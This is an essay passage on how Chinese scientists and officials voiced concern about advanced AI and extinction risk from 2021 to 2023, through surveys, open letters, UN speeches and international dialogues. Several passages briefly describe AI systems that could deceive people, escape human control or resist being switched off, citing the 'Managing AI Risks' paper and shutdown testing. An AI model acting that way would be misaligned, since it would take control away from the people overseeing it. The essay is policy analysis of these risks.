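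English readers could at once see an abstract of *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2021) in the journal's English record. It warns of "significant security risks" in the AGI era but doesn't mention an intelligence explosion or catastrophe. Brian Tse and others associated with Concordia later helped to translate the whole paper. They translated *anquan*, which can mean safety or security, as "security" throughout to avoid having to choose each time. By February 2022 a Concordia analyst had described the paper and quoted its recommendations in English in a talk to people concerned with existential risk. The analyst added that many Chinese safety researchers worked on robustness and interpretability rather than on giving AI the right goals.

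In its July 2022 report, CSET proposed a list of signs that China might be making progress towards advanced AI, including AI safety research and "attention to the control problem". An analyst using that list would have treated a paper like this one as a sign of Chinese ambition.

### The survey

Huang also joined the first discussions about the survey and helped the researchers reach other organisations. Zeng and Sun collected answers for *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* from 18 May to 14 July 2021. Anyone with the link could answer the 13 questions anonymously on a phone or computer, and skip any of them.

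The researchers shared the survey link on WeChat, in friend groups and on Moments, the app's news feed. They also invited experts through BAAI and three professional associations. They received 1,049 questionnaires and discarded 17 as invalid, leaving 1,032. About 29% of the respondents were AI scholars or developers, and another 27% worked in other natural sciences. Only about 5% were scholars in the humanities or social sciences. Sixty-three respondents held honours such as fellowships from the professional associations.

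Of all respondents, 68.41% said strong AI poses an existential risk and 77.13% said it should be developed. Among those with academic honours, the figures were 72.13% and 79.03%. That group was so small that the difference on existential risk amounts to two or three people, which is weak evidence that more eminent scientists were more worried. Across the whole sample, people who worked in AI were somewhat less likely than others to see an existential risk.

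When Zeng and Sun asked what the risks were, respondents most often mentioned problems arising from uncontrollable AI. Many also worried about unemployment and the gap between rich and poor. Some respondents with honours feared that strong AI would compete with people for resources, or attack those who did not share its ideology.

### How both majorities can hold

The two majorities correspond to 706 and 796 of the 1,032 people surveyed. Those figures add up to 470 more than the total, so at least 470 people, or about 46%, must have said both that strong AI poses an existential risk and that it should be developed. The number could be as high as 706.

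These respondents could answer yes to both questions without contradicting themselves. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can truthfully say that AI poses a risk, and may still think the gamble worth taking because they expect strong AI to cure diseases or prevent natural disasters. The survey didn't ask whether anything would justify a 1% chance of extinction. The question about development didn't specify when or under what conditions, so a yes could mean "once we know how to control it" or "as fast as possible."

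Two other results support the same conclusion. Most respondents didn't expect strong AI within ten years, which would leave time to work on the danger. About 69% thought that strong AI can live in harmony with humans. At least 380 of them must also have seen an existential risk, so they evidently considered that risk avoidable.

Huang and Zeng each combined the two attitudes. CSET calls Huang, who put his name to the sentence about catastrophe, an outspoken advocate of artificial superintelligence. It introduces Zeng as a safety advocate who would be expected to oppose general AI, but quotes him in favour of it because some general ability might make a system more robust in unexpected situations. Zeng and Sun concluded that preventing strong AI would go against the views of the majority, and that people must not ignore the existential risk.

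This also weakens Kelley's 2023 argument that Chinese optimism about AI is evidence of a loose safety culture. Respondents can be hopeful about AI on the whole and still think it might kill everyone, and a poll that measures only which feeling is stronger will not show that fear.

### What the numbers can show

The survey used a convenience sample of people Zeng and Sun could reach. A survey link that an AI ethics group shares among friends tends to reach people who already care about AI ethics, and those with strong opinions are more likely to answer. So the result doesn't mean that 68% of Chinese people, or even of Chinese AI researchers, saw an existential risk in 2021. A larger sample recruited through the same channels would have had the same problem.

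The yes-or-no questions are a further limitation because they don't distinguish vague unease from serious worry. A later survey shows how much the method can matter. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024, using a scale with a neutral option. Only 17.32% agreed that AI could pose an extinction-level threat, and 63.71% disagreed.

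The difference between the two surveys does not show that concern collapsed in three years. Corvino and Li asked students, whom they paid a small sum, about "machines with AI", whereas Zeng and Sun had asked a mixed group about strong AI, which by definition equals or surpasses people. The students' answers were also inconsistent. They ranked AI as the least likely of several causes of human extinction, but when they chose the most worrying risk from AI, existential risk received the second-highest number of first-choice votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy. Large majorities in both surveys favoured AI, but the level of fear is much less certain.

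Zeng and Sun also made a mistake about dates that later spread. They reported that about 89% of respondents chose "after 2120" or an earlier date, and inferred that Chinese respondents expected strong AI later than foreign experts did. An earlier international survey, which CSET cites, had found the opposite, with Chinese machine-learning researchers giving a median of 28 years until human-level AI and American ones 76. Zeng and Sun's range covers every possible date, so the 89% figure shows only how many respondents expected strong AI at some time. The most popular single answer was 2050. Corvino and Li then wrote that around 90% expected it only after 2120.

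In the summer of 2021, before ChatGPT and before Xi had called for human control of AI, about 700 people surveyed in China, including some 44 of the 63 with academic honours, said that strong AI could threaten humanity's existence. Although the sample was biased, it is enough to refute the claim that hardly anyone in China had thought about this risk.

No one abroad could have cited these figures before Zeng and Sun published them in the spring of 2023. They had finished collecting their answers a year before CSET wrote, in July 2022, that it knew of no popular surveys of how the Chinese felt about general AI. CSET's own 2020 survey of Chinese researchers had asked whether brain-inspired AI would lead to AGI (74% said yes).

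## Chinese signatures on the open letters of 2023

In the spring of 2023, Zeng Yi published the survey on strong AI that Huang Tiejun had helped him with, and both men signed the pause letter. Two months later, Zeng and two professors at Tsinghua signed a one-sentence statement about human extinction from AI. Both texts came out in English, so this time readers abroad did not have to wait for a translation. Some of the most famous people in computing also signed them, and newspapers everywhere were writing about ChatGPT at the time.

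### What the pause would have required

The pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March and became public about a week later. It called for an immediate pause of at least six months on training models more powerful than GPT-4. The pause had to be public and verifiable and "include all key actors", and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write common safety protocols, which outside auditors would oversee. Other AI research could continue.

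Schmidt objected that a ban above GPT-4's level would at first stop American laboratories and let Chinese ones, whose models were weaker, catch up. The pause was meant to include "all key actors", which partly answers this objection, because a Chinese company that reached the threshold during the pause would have had to stop too. But the letter doesn't specify who would check compliance, in China or anywhere else. The institute offered the text in French, Arabic and Brazilian Portuguese but not in Chinese, a strange omission for an appeal that had to reach every key actor.

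In the first days, a name on the list was weak evidence that the person had signed. The Future of Life Institute admitted in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the letter had leaked before publication and that some people had maliciously added the names of others. It then improved its checks and vouched for the names at the top. It also acknowledged that not every signer agreed with the whole text.

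### Zeng and Huang on pausing

Zeng's signature is not in doubt, because he explained it in an interview on 12 May 2023 with Wenhui Bao, the Shanghai newspaper that had hosted the 2017 debate. He warned that generative AI was developing so fast that a potential risk could become a real one within weeks. Companies were all building large models, he said, but few talked about how to prevent harm. He therefore thought a pause was necessary, but he didn't think six months would be long enough to work out the risks and guard against them. He called the six months a proposal to try, and much better than no preparation at all.

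In the same interview, Zeng described current AI as an information-processing tool that only looks intelligent and has no real understanding. He worried that people were already using such tools to replace human decisions, although a tool cannot take responsibility for anything. He based his case for a pause on much the same observation that William Wang had made in 2015, when Wang cited the clumsiness of machines as a reason not to worry.

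His view on speed had not changed by February 2026. In an interview excerpted by China Daily, he told a People's Daily commentator that it is better to "slow down a bit" and lay a foundation for safety than to seek quick success. By then he was talking about superintelligence, and he doubted that training models on human feedback, the usual way to give them human values, would work on it.

Huang's later remarks are harder to reconcile with his signature. In a mid-2025 interview he said the pause letter was the reason OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* calls this implausible, since OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime. The interviewer also asked him whether pushing for both capability and safety was a contradiction, a word that in Chinese literally means "spear-shield". Huang answered that people should not blunt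 a spear because it is too sharp, but should build stronger shields. He said the right response to danger was to speed up defences rather than slow down the technology.

The essay remarks that a six-month pause may not blunt the spear but does interrupt the sharpening. Huang gave no sign that he regretted signing, so he may have seen the letter mainly as a way to gain time to build the shields. His position depends on people building them. He has called for as much investment in addressing the risks as in development, but has doubted that this will happen. BAAI, which he chairs, has not been a major producer of safety research.

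### Other signers, and people who disagreed

Several less prominent people in mainland China and Hong Kong also signed, and some gave their reasons in the South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*. Cai Hengjin of Wuhan University thought people had "only … a couple of years" before AI outgrew their imagination. He said people couldn't just pray that a smarter AI would still have compassion for humans, and he wanted to use the remaining time to coach it in the metaverse. Zhang Yizhe of the Nanjing University of Science and Technology, who didn't agree with everything in the letter, wanted big companies to coordinate their work on language models and mentioned job losses. Alfonso Ngan, an associate dean at the University of Hong Kong, talked about homework and said his university was asking students not to use ChatGPT for a semester while it decided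 on a policy.

So a Chinese signature on the pause letter could reflect anything from fear of superintelligence to concern about exams. The same was surely true of many Western signatures. A signature without an explanation like Zeng's shows only that the signatory wanted more caution about something.

Zeng's group, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, tried to find out how many people in China agreed with him. Its *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023) covers 566 people who had answered an online questionnaire by 4 April. About 27% supported the pause, and almost 6% wanted to pause research on all large models. About 31% were opposed, and nearly 30% thought a pause would have no effect. That is roughly 187 people for some kind of pause and 173 against, so neither side had a majority.

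Some supporters wrote that they feared for human existence, or that models might become conscious and enslave people. One objection was that the call for a pause was "just a show". Almost 91% wanted a compulsory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model that serves the public, and even among people who work on large models, 81% did. That question was much easier to agree with because it left out what the framework would forbid. The sample probably has the same bias as the 2021 survey. Even so, about 85% expected large models to have a positive effect on society and on themselves.

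### The sentence of 30 May

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* asks for much less than the pause letter. It reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." It includes no deadline, threshold or policy, and the center kept it short so that people who disagreed about remedies could still sign it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, though none of their companies had agreed to pause.

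The day after the statement's release, TechNode counted more than 370 signers and named three Chinese experts among them, or about 0.8%. Wasil and Durgin cite a figure of 26% for China's share of the world's top AI researchers in 2022, by origin. At that rate, the list would have had about 96 Chinese names. The comparison is rough, since some of those researchers work abroad and many signers were executives, philosophers or climate scientists. A San Francisco nonprofit also collected the names, and it probably reached people in its own circle first. The three signatures show that some senior Chinese scientists agreed with the statement, but their small share is poor evidence of what the rest thought.

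The list has grown since then, and its first fifty names now include two more people with posts in China: Alvin Wang Graylin, listed as China president of the Taiwanese electronics company HTC, and Jianyi Zhang, a professor at the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute. They may have signed later, or TechNode may have missed them. Five names in fifty is a much higher proportion than three in 370, but the fifty are hardly a random sample, since they include people as prominent as Bill Gates.

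The three original signers differ a good deal in rank:

- **Zhang Ya-Qin** was an executive at Microsoft and then president of Baidu before he became the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). The Chinese Academy of Engineering has him as a foreign member.
- **Zeng Yi** directs a laboratory for brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and had led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles. He is also one of seven experts on the science ministry's AI governance committee, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1*. This is the committee that wrote in 2021 that AI must always be under human control.
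- **Zhan Xianyuan** is an assistant professor at Tsinghua, and much the most junior of the three.

### What Zeng and Zhang meant

Five days after the statement came out, Zeng defended it in the Global Times, a newspaper owned by the party's People's Daily. His institute, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, reprinted the article as *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI*. He wrote that both open letters were meant to find a way to develop AI steadily, not to hinder it. He argued that AI belongs with pandemics and nuclear war because all three are hard to predict, affect everyone and can kill on a huge scale.

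Zeng then described two ways AI might threaten human survival. In the long term, a superintelligence might regard people as ants and compete with them for resources. But he thought the more urgent danger was the short-term one, from AI that is not intelligent at all and makes mistakes people can't foresee. Because such a system doesn't understand what a human is or what death means, it could endanger human survival without recognizing it, and people might not notice in time. He also said that AI could exploit hatred and prejudice among people, and mentioned autonomous weapons.

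Zeng's argument is almost the reverse of Yu Hai's view in 2017 that people could stay calm because machines lack consciousness. But his short-term scenario works only if people have already put the machine in charge of something deadly, such as a nuclear arsenal, and even then it is easier to see how millions would die than how everyone would. He did not explain how disinformation and weapons would threaten the survival of humanity. Most of what he feared in the short term is better described as catastrophic risk.

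His remedies went further than the statement. He wanted developers to solve as many safety problems as they could. He also called for "extreme and stress testing" for every way AI might threaten human existence, and for a Global AI Safety Committee that included all countries. He conceded that perhaps only a minority had signed, but expected the majority to follow.

On 19 May 2023, eleven days before the statement, the state broadcaster CGTN carried Zhang Ya-Qin's view that countries should put safety and responsibility above technical and industrial progress (*AI safety and responsibility above all else*, 2023). In a Chinese magazine that year, he compared every technology to nuclear technology. He said that if humanity had a choice, "perhaps it would be best not to discover dangerous materials like uranium ..." (translation quoted from Wasil and Durgin).

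The condition is important because humanity had no such choice about uranium, and Zhang evidently didn't think it had one about AI. Uranium also fuels power stations, and doctors once treated cancer with radium, so the comparison suggests careful handling more than a ban. Zhang doesn't seem to oppose AI, though the remark about uranium might give that impression on its own. He runs an institute for applying AI in industry, and his article's English title is "Embracing AI by Prioritizing Values over Technology".

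### Conviction, tolerance and policy

The signatures of Zeng and Zhang are good evidence of personal conviction. Both explained their positions in public, and Zeng had been writing about the subject for years. Zhang's record before 2023 is thinner, but that autumn he helped to convene a series of international dialogues on AI safety, and he was still taking part in April 2026, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). People who sign only to be associated with other signers don't usually stay involved for three years. For Zhan, the only evidence is his signature. The Center for AI Safety verified its signers by email or in person, so the names are genuine.

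The signatures also show that the authorities tolerated this kind of talk. Wenhui Bao, CGTN and the Global Times, which all answer to the party, gave the signers space within a few weeks. The Wenhui Bao interview was in Chinese and explained to Chinese readers why a Chinese scientist wanted to pause AI, though the Global Times article was in English and might have been meant for foreigners. China Daily's *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2023), its editorial column of 3 April, agreed with him and declared it time to press "a suspension button" for giant AI systems, as the only way to stop them from becoming uncontrollable.

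Neither man seems to have suffered for signing. Zeng addressed the UN Security Council that July and, as MIRI notes, later joined the leadership of the body that China presents as its AI safety institute. Tsinghua AIR reported in 2025 that Zhang had received the government's highest award for foreign experts. The award was for training engineers and scientists, so it doesn't mean that Beijing approved of the extinction statement, but it does suggest that signing had not made him an embarrassment.

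The signatures are very weak evidence of official policy. Zeng signed as a professor, not on behalf of his government committee. The government's own draft rules for generative AI, which the internet regulator published on 11 April, dealt instead with the sources of training data, the labelling of AI output and liability for harm. The final version, in July, dropped some of the strictest requirements and did not address extreme risks such as loss of control, as Concordia AI pointed out. China Daily's column is weak evidence too, because an editorial in an English-language state newspaper doesn't bind a ministry, and no ministry ordered a pause.

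The signers may have influenced the government rather than the other way round. The Carnegie Endowment thinks that leading Chinese scientists helped make AI safety a legitimate subject for policy, though secondary to economic growth, by signing the extinction statement and attending the British summit that November. This is plausible, but nobody can separate the effect of three signatures from that of the summit or ChatGPT.

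### Who did not sign

None of the three Chinese signatories of the extinction statement headed a Chinese AI company. The chief executives of the three leading Western laboratories had all signed, and the organisers pointed out Meta as the exception. Huang, whose institute had built large language models, was the nearest Chinese equivalent to a laboratory head on the pause letter, but he did not sign the extinction statement. Neither did Gao Wen, his co-author on the paper about AGI risk. Robin Li, the chief executive of Baidu, did not sign it either, although he had warned of losing control of advanced AI in a speech four days earlier.

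A photo caption beside China Daily's column reported that leading Chinese companies did not want a pause or slowdown, and promised to develop AI responsibly instead. If a pause would "simply benefit China", as Schmidt thought, these companies should have welcomed it. Perhaps they feared that Chinese regulators would extend it to them, or just disliked the idea of stopping, as most companies would.

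Chinese executives had nothing to lose by signing the extinction statement, so their absence from it needs another explanation. Sheehan's point that they are reluctant to take part in public debate partly explains it. They may also not have been asked to sign, or may have had little to say on the subject yet. Concordia's report of October 2023, summarised in *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, found Chinese laboratories largely passive about the risks of the most advanced models. Most of the tests they disclosed were for truthfulness and toxic content, and few were for dangerous capabilities.

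In December 2024, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Zhipu AI, Huawei and others did sign a domestic pledge on AI *anquan*. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns against reading the pledge as proof that China and the West now worry about the same things.

### How the press treated the names

The organisers did little to publicise the Chinese signatures. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists "AI professors from Chinese universities" among the notable signers, without naming them. China was the only country with its own item on the list, so someone at the center had seen that Chinese support mattered. But a reporter who read only the release would not have learned that a former president of Baidu and a member of a Chinese government committee had signed.

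Most reporters wrote about the industry. In the New York Times, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) opened with the people building the technology and the executives of three leading AI companies. A wire report in The Business Standard, *Experts raise 'risk of extinction' from AI*, mentioned professors from Harvard to "China's Tsinghua University". The trade site Tech Newsday did name Zhang in *AI experts advocate mitigating extinction risk*, apparently because he was near the top of the list, between Dawn Song of Berkeley and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, but it gave only his title.

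The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) mentioned no Chinese signer. It did discuss the suspicion that talk of doom was good marketing for people like Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. That suspicion was fair to raise about Altman, but it hardly applied to Zeng, who worked for a state academy and had nothing to sell, so his signature would have been useful evidence.

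The Chinese signers of the pause letter got more attention, and some of it was hostile. Firstpost, an Indian outlet, used several of the quotations from the South China Morning Post in an article headed *Musk and China have ulterior motive in calling for pause*. Foreigners could therefore take Chinese scientists' silence to mean that China didn't care, and their warnings to mean that China wanted America to stop.

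Chinese newspapers also gave the most room to Western names. Wenhui Bao centred its page of 12 May on Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and ran Zeng's interview beside it. The main article assured readers that the signers of the pause letter feared AI would take the meaning out of human life, not that it would soon surpass human intelligence, although the newspaper had just quoted the letter's questions about minds that might replace us and about losing control of civilisation. Liang Zheng, a specialist in AI governance at Tsinghua, offered further reassurance, saying that people had put brakes on cars before selling them widely and were still adding airbags a century later. TechNode was the one that named all three signers of the extinction statement, and it noted that Zeng had co-written an article in 2020 on overcoming barriers to cooperation between cultures on AI ethics.

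## Chinese statements at conferences and international meetings in 2023

On 10 June 2023, eleven days after the extinction statement, a conference in Beijing devoted a whole day to the risks of AGI. Over the next five months, Chinese officials and scholars spoke about those risks at the United Nations and at two gatherings in England. The signatures that spring had committed only the signers. Some of the later statements committed the Chinese state, at least on paper, while others came from professors who used similar words to the officials and sometimes sat in the same room as them.

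### BAAI's day on AGI risk

People call BAAI's annual conference the "AI Spring Festival Gala", after the New Year television show, because it attracts so many famous researchers, according to China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* (2023). More than 200 scholars and practitioners took part in 2023, some online. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening. The next day BAAI and Concordia AI ran a forum on AI safety and alignment, with speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and several Chinese universities. Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024) notes that the conference had never before spent a full day on the risks of AGI.

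Sam Altman opened the forum by video and Geoffrey Hinton gave the closing talk. Among the Chinese speakers, Huang Tiejun said it would be hard for people to control something more intelligent than themselves. According to Concordia AI, he argued that people know too little about building safe AI to close the discussion. Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell of Berkeley discussed how countries could cooperate before an AGI arms race begins. Six years earlier, in Shanghai, Jiang Xiaoyuan had seen no way to avoid such a race.

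Huang also used the conference to release Wu Dao 3.0, BAAI's new family of models, as open source (Synced, *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton*, 2023). Anyone can download and keep an open model, so BAAI could not recall these after release. They were small compared with the leading American models, and the immediate danger was probably slight. BAAI's new testing system scored models on accuracy, efficiency and robustness. A model could do well on all three and still deceive people, which was Hinton's main worry.

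Yann LeCun of Meta was not worried. He told the conference that AI was nowhere near human-level intelligence and that developers could keep future systems safe by setting their goals properly.

The forum produced speeches, but neither Synced nor Concordia AI reported a joint statement. Foreign journalists wrote mainly about Altman. Bloomberg's *OpenAI's CEO Calls on China to Help Shape AI Safety Guidelines* (2023) opened with his view that China should play a key role in making AI safe. Journalists evidently considered an American executive's appeal to China more newsworthy than the views of the Chinese scientists who already agreed with him.

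### The Security Council, 18 July

Five weeks later the UN Security Council held its first formal debate on AI. Britain, which held the presidency that month, called the meeting. The Council's official record, *9381st meeting* (2023), lists two outside experts, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

Zeng told the council that he was giving his "personal view" and that AI carries a risk of human extinction in both the near and long term. For the near term, he repeated his warning from June about AI that exploits human weaknesses without understanding what it is doing. For the long term, he said that nobody has given a superintelligence a practical reason to protect humankind, and that finding one may take decades. He asked the council to consider a working group on both risks, and he wanted humans to keep the final decision on using nuclear weapons. According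 to MIRI, the Global Times printed a version of the speech the next day, so a party newspaper had again carried his warning.

China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, spoke later in the meeting for his government, in Chinese. He listed five principles: ethics first, safety and controllability, fairness, openness, and peaceful use. Under the first, he said that ethical norms and laws should keep AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse", as the Chinese mission translated it. The Chinese idiom, 脱缰的野马, can describe almost anything that gets out of hand, including prices.

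The second principle is better evidence of what Zhang meant, because it explained the old phrase *anquan kekong* ("safe and controllable"). He said countries must ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur" and that machines do not kill on their own. They must also test AI throughout its life, so that humankind can press a button to stop it at critical moments. Most earlier official texts did not make clear who was supposed to control what, but Zhang's speech specified that humans must control machines. The 2021 Ethical Norms had also specified human control, but a committee of experts wrote them.

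In the Chinese record of the UN Security Council (2023), Zhang asks for a 停止键, or "stop button". The Chinese mission used the same term in its own English text, which survives in AGORA's *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023), but the UN's translators wrote "pause button". Four months after the pause letter, that wording could have suggested to English readers that China wanted a pause in AI development, when Zhang was asking for a way to switch off a system.

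He began by listing invasions of privacy, false information, inequality, lost jobs and misuse by terrorists as dangers. He did not mention extinction or superintelligence, although he thanked Zeng for his briefing. He also accused certain developed countries of seeking "technological hegemony" and obstructing the progress of others. In Chinese he attacked the "small yard, high fence" (小院高墙), the Biden administration's name for its restrictions on technology exports. The UN's translators translated this as "exclusive clubs", which hid the reference to Washington.

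Concordia AI concluded that Zhang's remarks on human control suggest that the Chinese government was aware of and concerned about extreme AI risks. Zhang was certainly aware of the idea of losing control, but it is harder to tell whether he had extreme risks in mind, because a stop button would be just as useful on an autonomous weapon.

The Chinese delegate said more about losing control of AI than the American did. Jeffrey DeLaurentis, the US delegate, talked about disinformation, bias, cyberattacks, human rights and the military chain of command, and said that no state should use AI to censor or repress people. He did not mention the possibility of AI that its makers cannot stop. Mozambique's delegate went further than either of them and proposed a treaty if credible evidence emerged that AI poses an existential risk. Russia's delegate doubted that AI had much to do with international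 security. The meeting ended without a decision.

This time the press did cover the Chinese statement. Reuters began its report with Zhang's warning about AI, and the South China Morning Post ran the story as *China says AI should not become a 'runaway horse'*. The first sentence of Global News' *UN Security Council holds 1st meeting on AI* (2023) pairs Zhang's warning with the American one about censorship and repression. A reader could easily take this as another exchange between rivals, though the two governments were describing different dangers and did not contradict each other.

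### Xi's initiative of October

On 18 October Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a meeting about China's programme of overseas investment. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4* calls it the most comprehensive document on international AI governance that China had issued. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs had posted the English text, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), on its website by 20 October. Three days later, Zhang (2023), in *Global AI Governance Initiative*, asked the UN to circulate it as a General Assembly document. The initiative states the position of China's leader, which any Chinese diplomat can be expected to repeat, but it does not bind companies.

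The fifth of its eleven points is mostly about testing. It calls on governments to assess AI according to its level of risk, and on research and development bodies to make AI more explainable and predictable and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". In 2021, the science ministry's committee had written, "Ensure that AI is always under human control." Sheehan treats the new wording as an echo of the old, and it is hard to read it otherwise.

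The sentence carried more authority in Xi's initiative than in the committee's text, but it lost some of its content. The initiative addresses the demand only to AI developers, whereas the committee had also included suppliers and users. It leaves out the right to end an AI system's operation, which was in the committee's text, and doesn't mention Zhang's stop button. Xi's text therefore gave laboratories less guidance than the committee's on how to keep AI "under human control".

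Much of the initiative is about fairness between countries. It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, a clear reference to American chip controls. It calls for developing countries to have a greater voice and supports UN discussions on a new international institution to govern AI. It also calls on governments to work together against terrorists and criminals who misuse the technology.

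Those parts attracted attention abroad. IAPP's *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), a news item for privacy professionals, quoted the lines on equal rights and ideological divisions and mentioned "unpredictable risks", but left out human control. The omission was reasonable because the passages on fairness take up more of the text and are easier to understand. But Xi returned to the subject of human control in July 2026, when he told a conference in Shanghai that countries must keep refining their measures to "forestall loss of control", as MIRI notes.

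### Ditchley Park and "Managing AI Risks"

On the day of Xi's announcement, more than 20 scientists and policy experts began a three-day meeting at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua had convened it with Stuart Russell and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It was the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Only some of the participants signed a joint statement, according to Tsinghua AIR. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists nineteen signatories. CHAI, Russell's centre at Berkeley, published it on 31 October, the day before the British summit. Four of the nineteen held posts in mainland China: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and Zhang Hongjiang, the chairman of BAAI.

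None of them spoke for the Chinese government, and they were much more explicit about the risks than it was. They warned that AI might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction and that future systems may "escape human control altogether". They added that even a system that does what its makers want could weaken existing institutions.

In the English text, the signers believe that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". The Chinese text uses 将 ("will") instead of "may". The difference is smaller than it looks, because the Chinese text still predicts a risk rather than a disaster. But the Chinese wording is stronger, so it does not look like an attempt to soften the warning for Chinese readers.

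The signers also said that, to keep control, governments should make developers register any model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and submit it to independent audits. Governments should agree on red lines, and if a system crosses one, its operators must immediately shut down every copy. Developers should have to satisfy regulators, both during training and before release, that their most advanced models will not cross these lines.

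The registration proposal is much more useful than a stop button because it covers copies of a model. It is also hard to carry out, because a government can order a company to switch off its own servers but can't easily find every computer that runs a downloaded model. Zhang Hongjiang's signature is notable because his institute had released Wu Dao 3.0 to the public four months earlier. Those models may have been too weak to need registration, though the proposal gave no figure for the threshold.

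"Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress", a paper that came out the same month, has 24 authors, including several of the same people. Concordia AI counts four Chinese authors: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan of Tsinghua, and Gao Qiqi, a political scientist in Shanghai. The paper describes how autonomous systems might adopt harmful goals, deceive people and gain influence until nobody can take back control. According to the paper, this could kill a large part of humanity or even cause its extinction.

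Gao also belonged to the science ministry's governance committee. Xue chaired that committee, which had demanded human control in 2021, and he now signed a paper explaining how people might lose it. He signed only for himself, but the paper is some evidence of what he understood human control to mean by 2023. *Science* published a later version in May 2024 as *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), with Yao among the lead authors.

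Both texts also called for AI companies to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety or, in the paper's case, on safety and ethics. It is unclear how firmly the Chinese signers supported that figure. In late November Zhang Ya-Qin called for 10% of capital, according to Sixth Tone. He may have thought 10% more achievable or been addressing a different audience. Sixth Tone also reported Concordia AI's finding that the Chinese state had not yet made a major investment in safety research.

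### China at Bletchley Park

The British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Its foreign secretary, James Cleverly, had already argued for broad international participation in July, when he chaired a Security Council meeting that Zhang Jun attended. Cleverly said AI would affect every country, so Britain had to engage "the widest coalition of international actors".

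China sent Wu Zhaohui, a former AI researcher and the vice minister who had spoken at BAAI's opening. At the first plenary session he referred to Xi's initiative, called for better management of technological risks and for AI to remain under human control, and asked for more say for developing countries. He also said China was willing to talk with all sides about AI safety. Alibaba, Tencent, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Concordia AI also sent people. No Alibaba or Tencent executive was among the Chinese signers of the extinction statement, so the two companies' presence was new, though attending committed them to very little.

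Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the European Union. They resolved to support an international network of research on the safety of the most advanced AI and to continue a global dialogue. The declaration did not require them to change laws, test models or slow AI development.

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, told Elon Musk afterwards that he was "pleased" that China had taken part and had "ended up signing the same communique that everyone else did". "Ended up" suggests that he had not taken the signature for granted, though as host he also had a reason to present it as an achievement. The signature did little to change opinion abroad, if Sixth Tone was right in January 2024 that foreigners still believed China had no interest in AI ethics and risks. Sixth Tone is state-owned and had its own reasons to complain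 of this, but Mahnken later showed that at least one influential American did hold that belief.

China may have attended because its leaders were worried about the most advanced AI, or because they were worried that other countries would write the rules without them. Sheehan considered both explanations and thought China's signature was not enough to decide between them, since China gave up nothing by signing and its officials had often complained of exclusion.

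The fear of exclusion is the easier of the two to document. Zhang Jun attacked exclusive clubs in July, Xi opposed them in his October initiative, and Wu raised the representation of developing countries at the summit itself. Chinese officials also preferred to hold such talks at the UN. In its report after the summit, the Global Times (2023) described the UN in a section heading as the most suitable platform. China has a veto in the Security Council and many friendly governments in the General Assembly, whereas Britain chose who came to Bletchley.

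But a government can both fear AI and want a part in writing the rules, and the fear gives it more reason to want one. Wu also took his phrase about human control from a Chinese document written two years earlier for Chinese developers, so he did not have to invent the concern to please his hosts.

The government's demands on its own laboratories in autumn 2023 are better evidence of its concern about AI risk than anything its envoys said at the summit in England. Concordia AI describes two measures from that October, which give conflicting evidence. In one, the science ministry and nine other departments completed rules for reviewing the ethics of research. Institutions working in sensitive fields had to set up review committees of at least seven members. For some projects, including highly autonomous decision-making systems that could endanger safety or health, outside experts also had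 to approve the work before development began. These rules burdened Chinese researchers and did nothing to secure China a seat at a summit, although the category of autonomous systems could include self-driving cars as well as AGI.

The other measure was TC260's draft of safety requirements for generative AI. A company would have to put 1,000 test questions to its model and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. The 31 risks on the draft's checklist were mostly about content and people's rights, and a model could pass without being tested for whether it would resist being switched off.

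## Why Western debate took little notice

By November 2023 Chinese scientists and officials had been warning about advanced AI, some clearly and some vaguely, for almost nine years. These are the main cases:

| Date | Speaker and text | Risk named | In English | Reception abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
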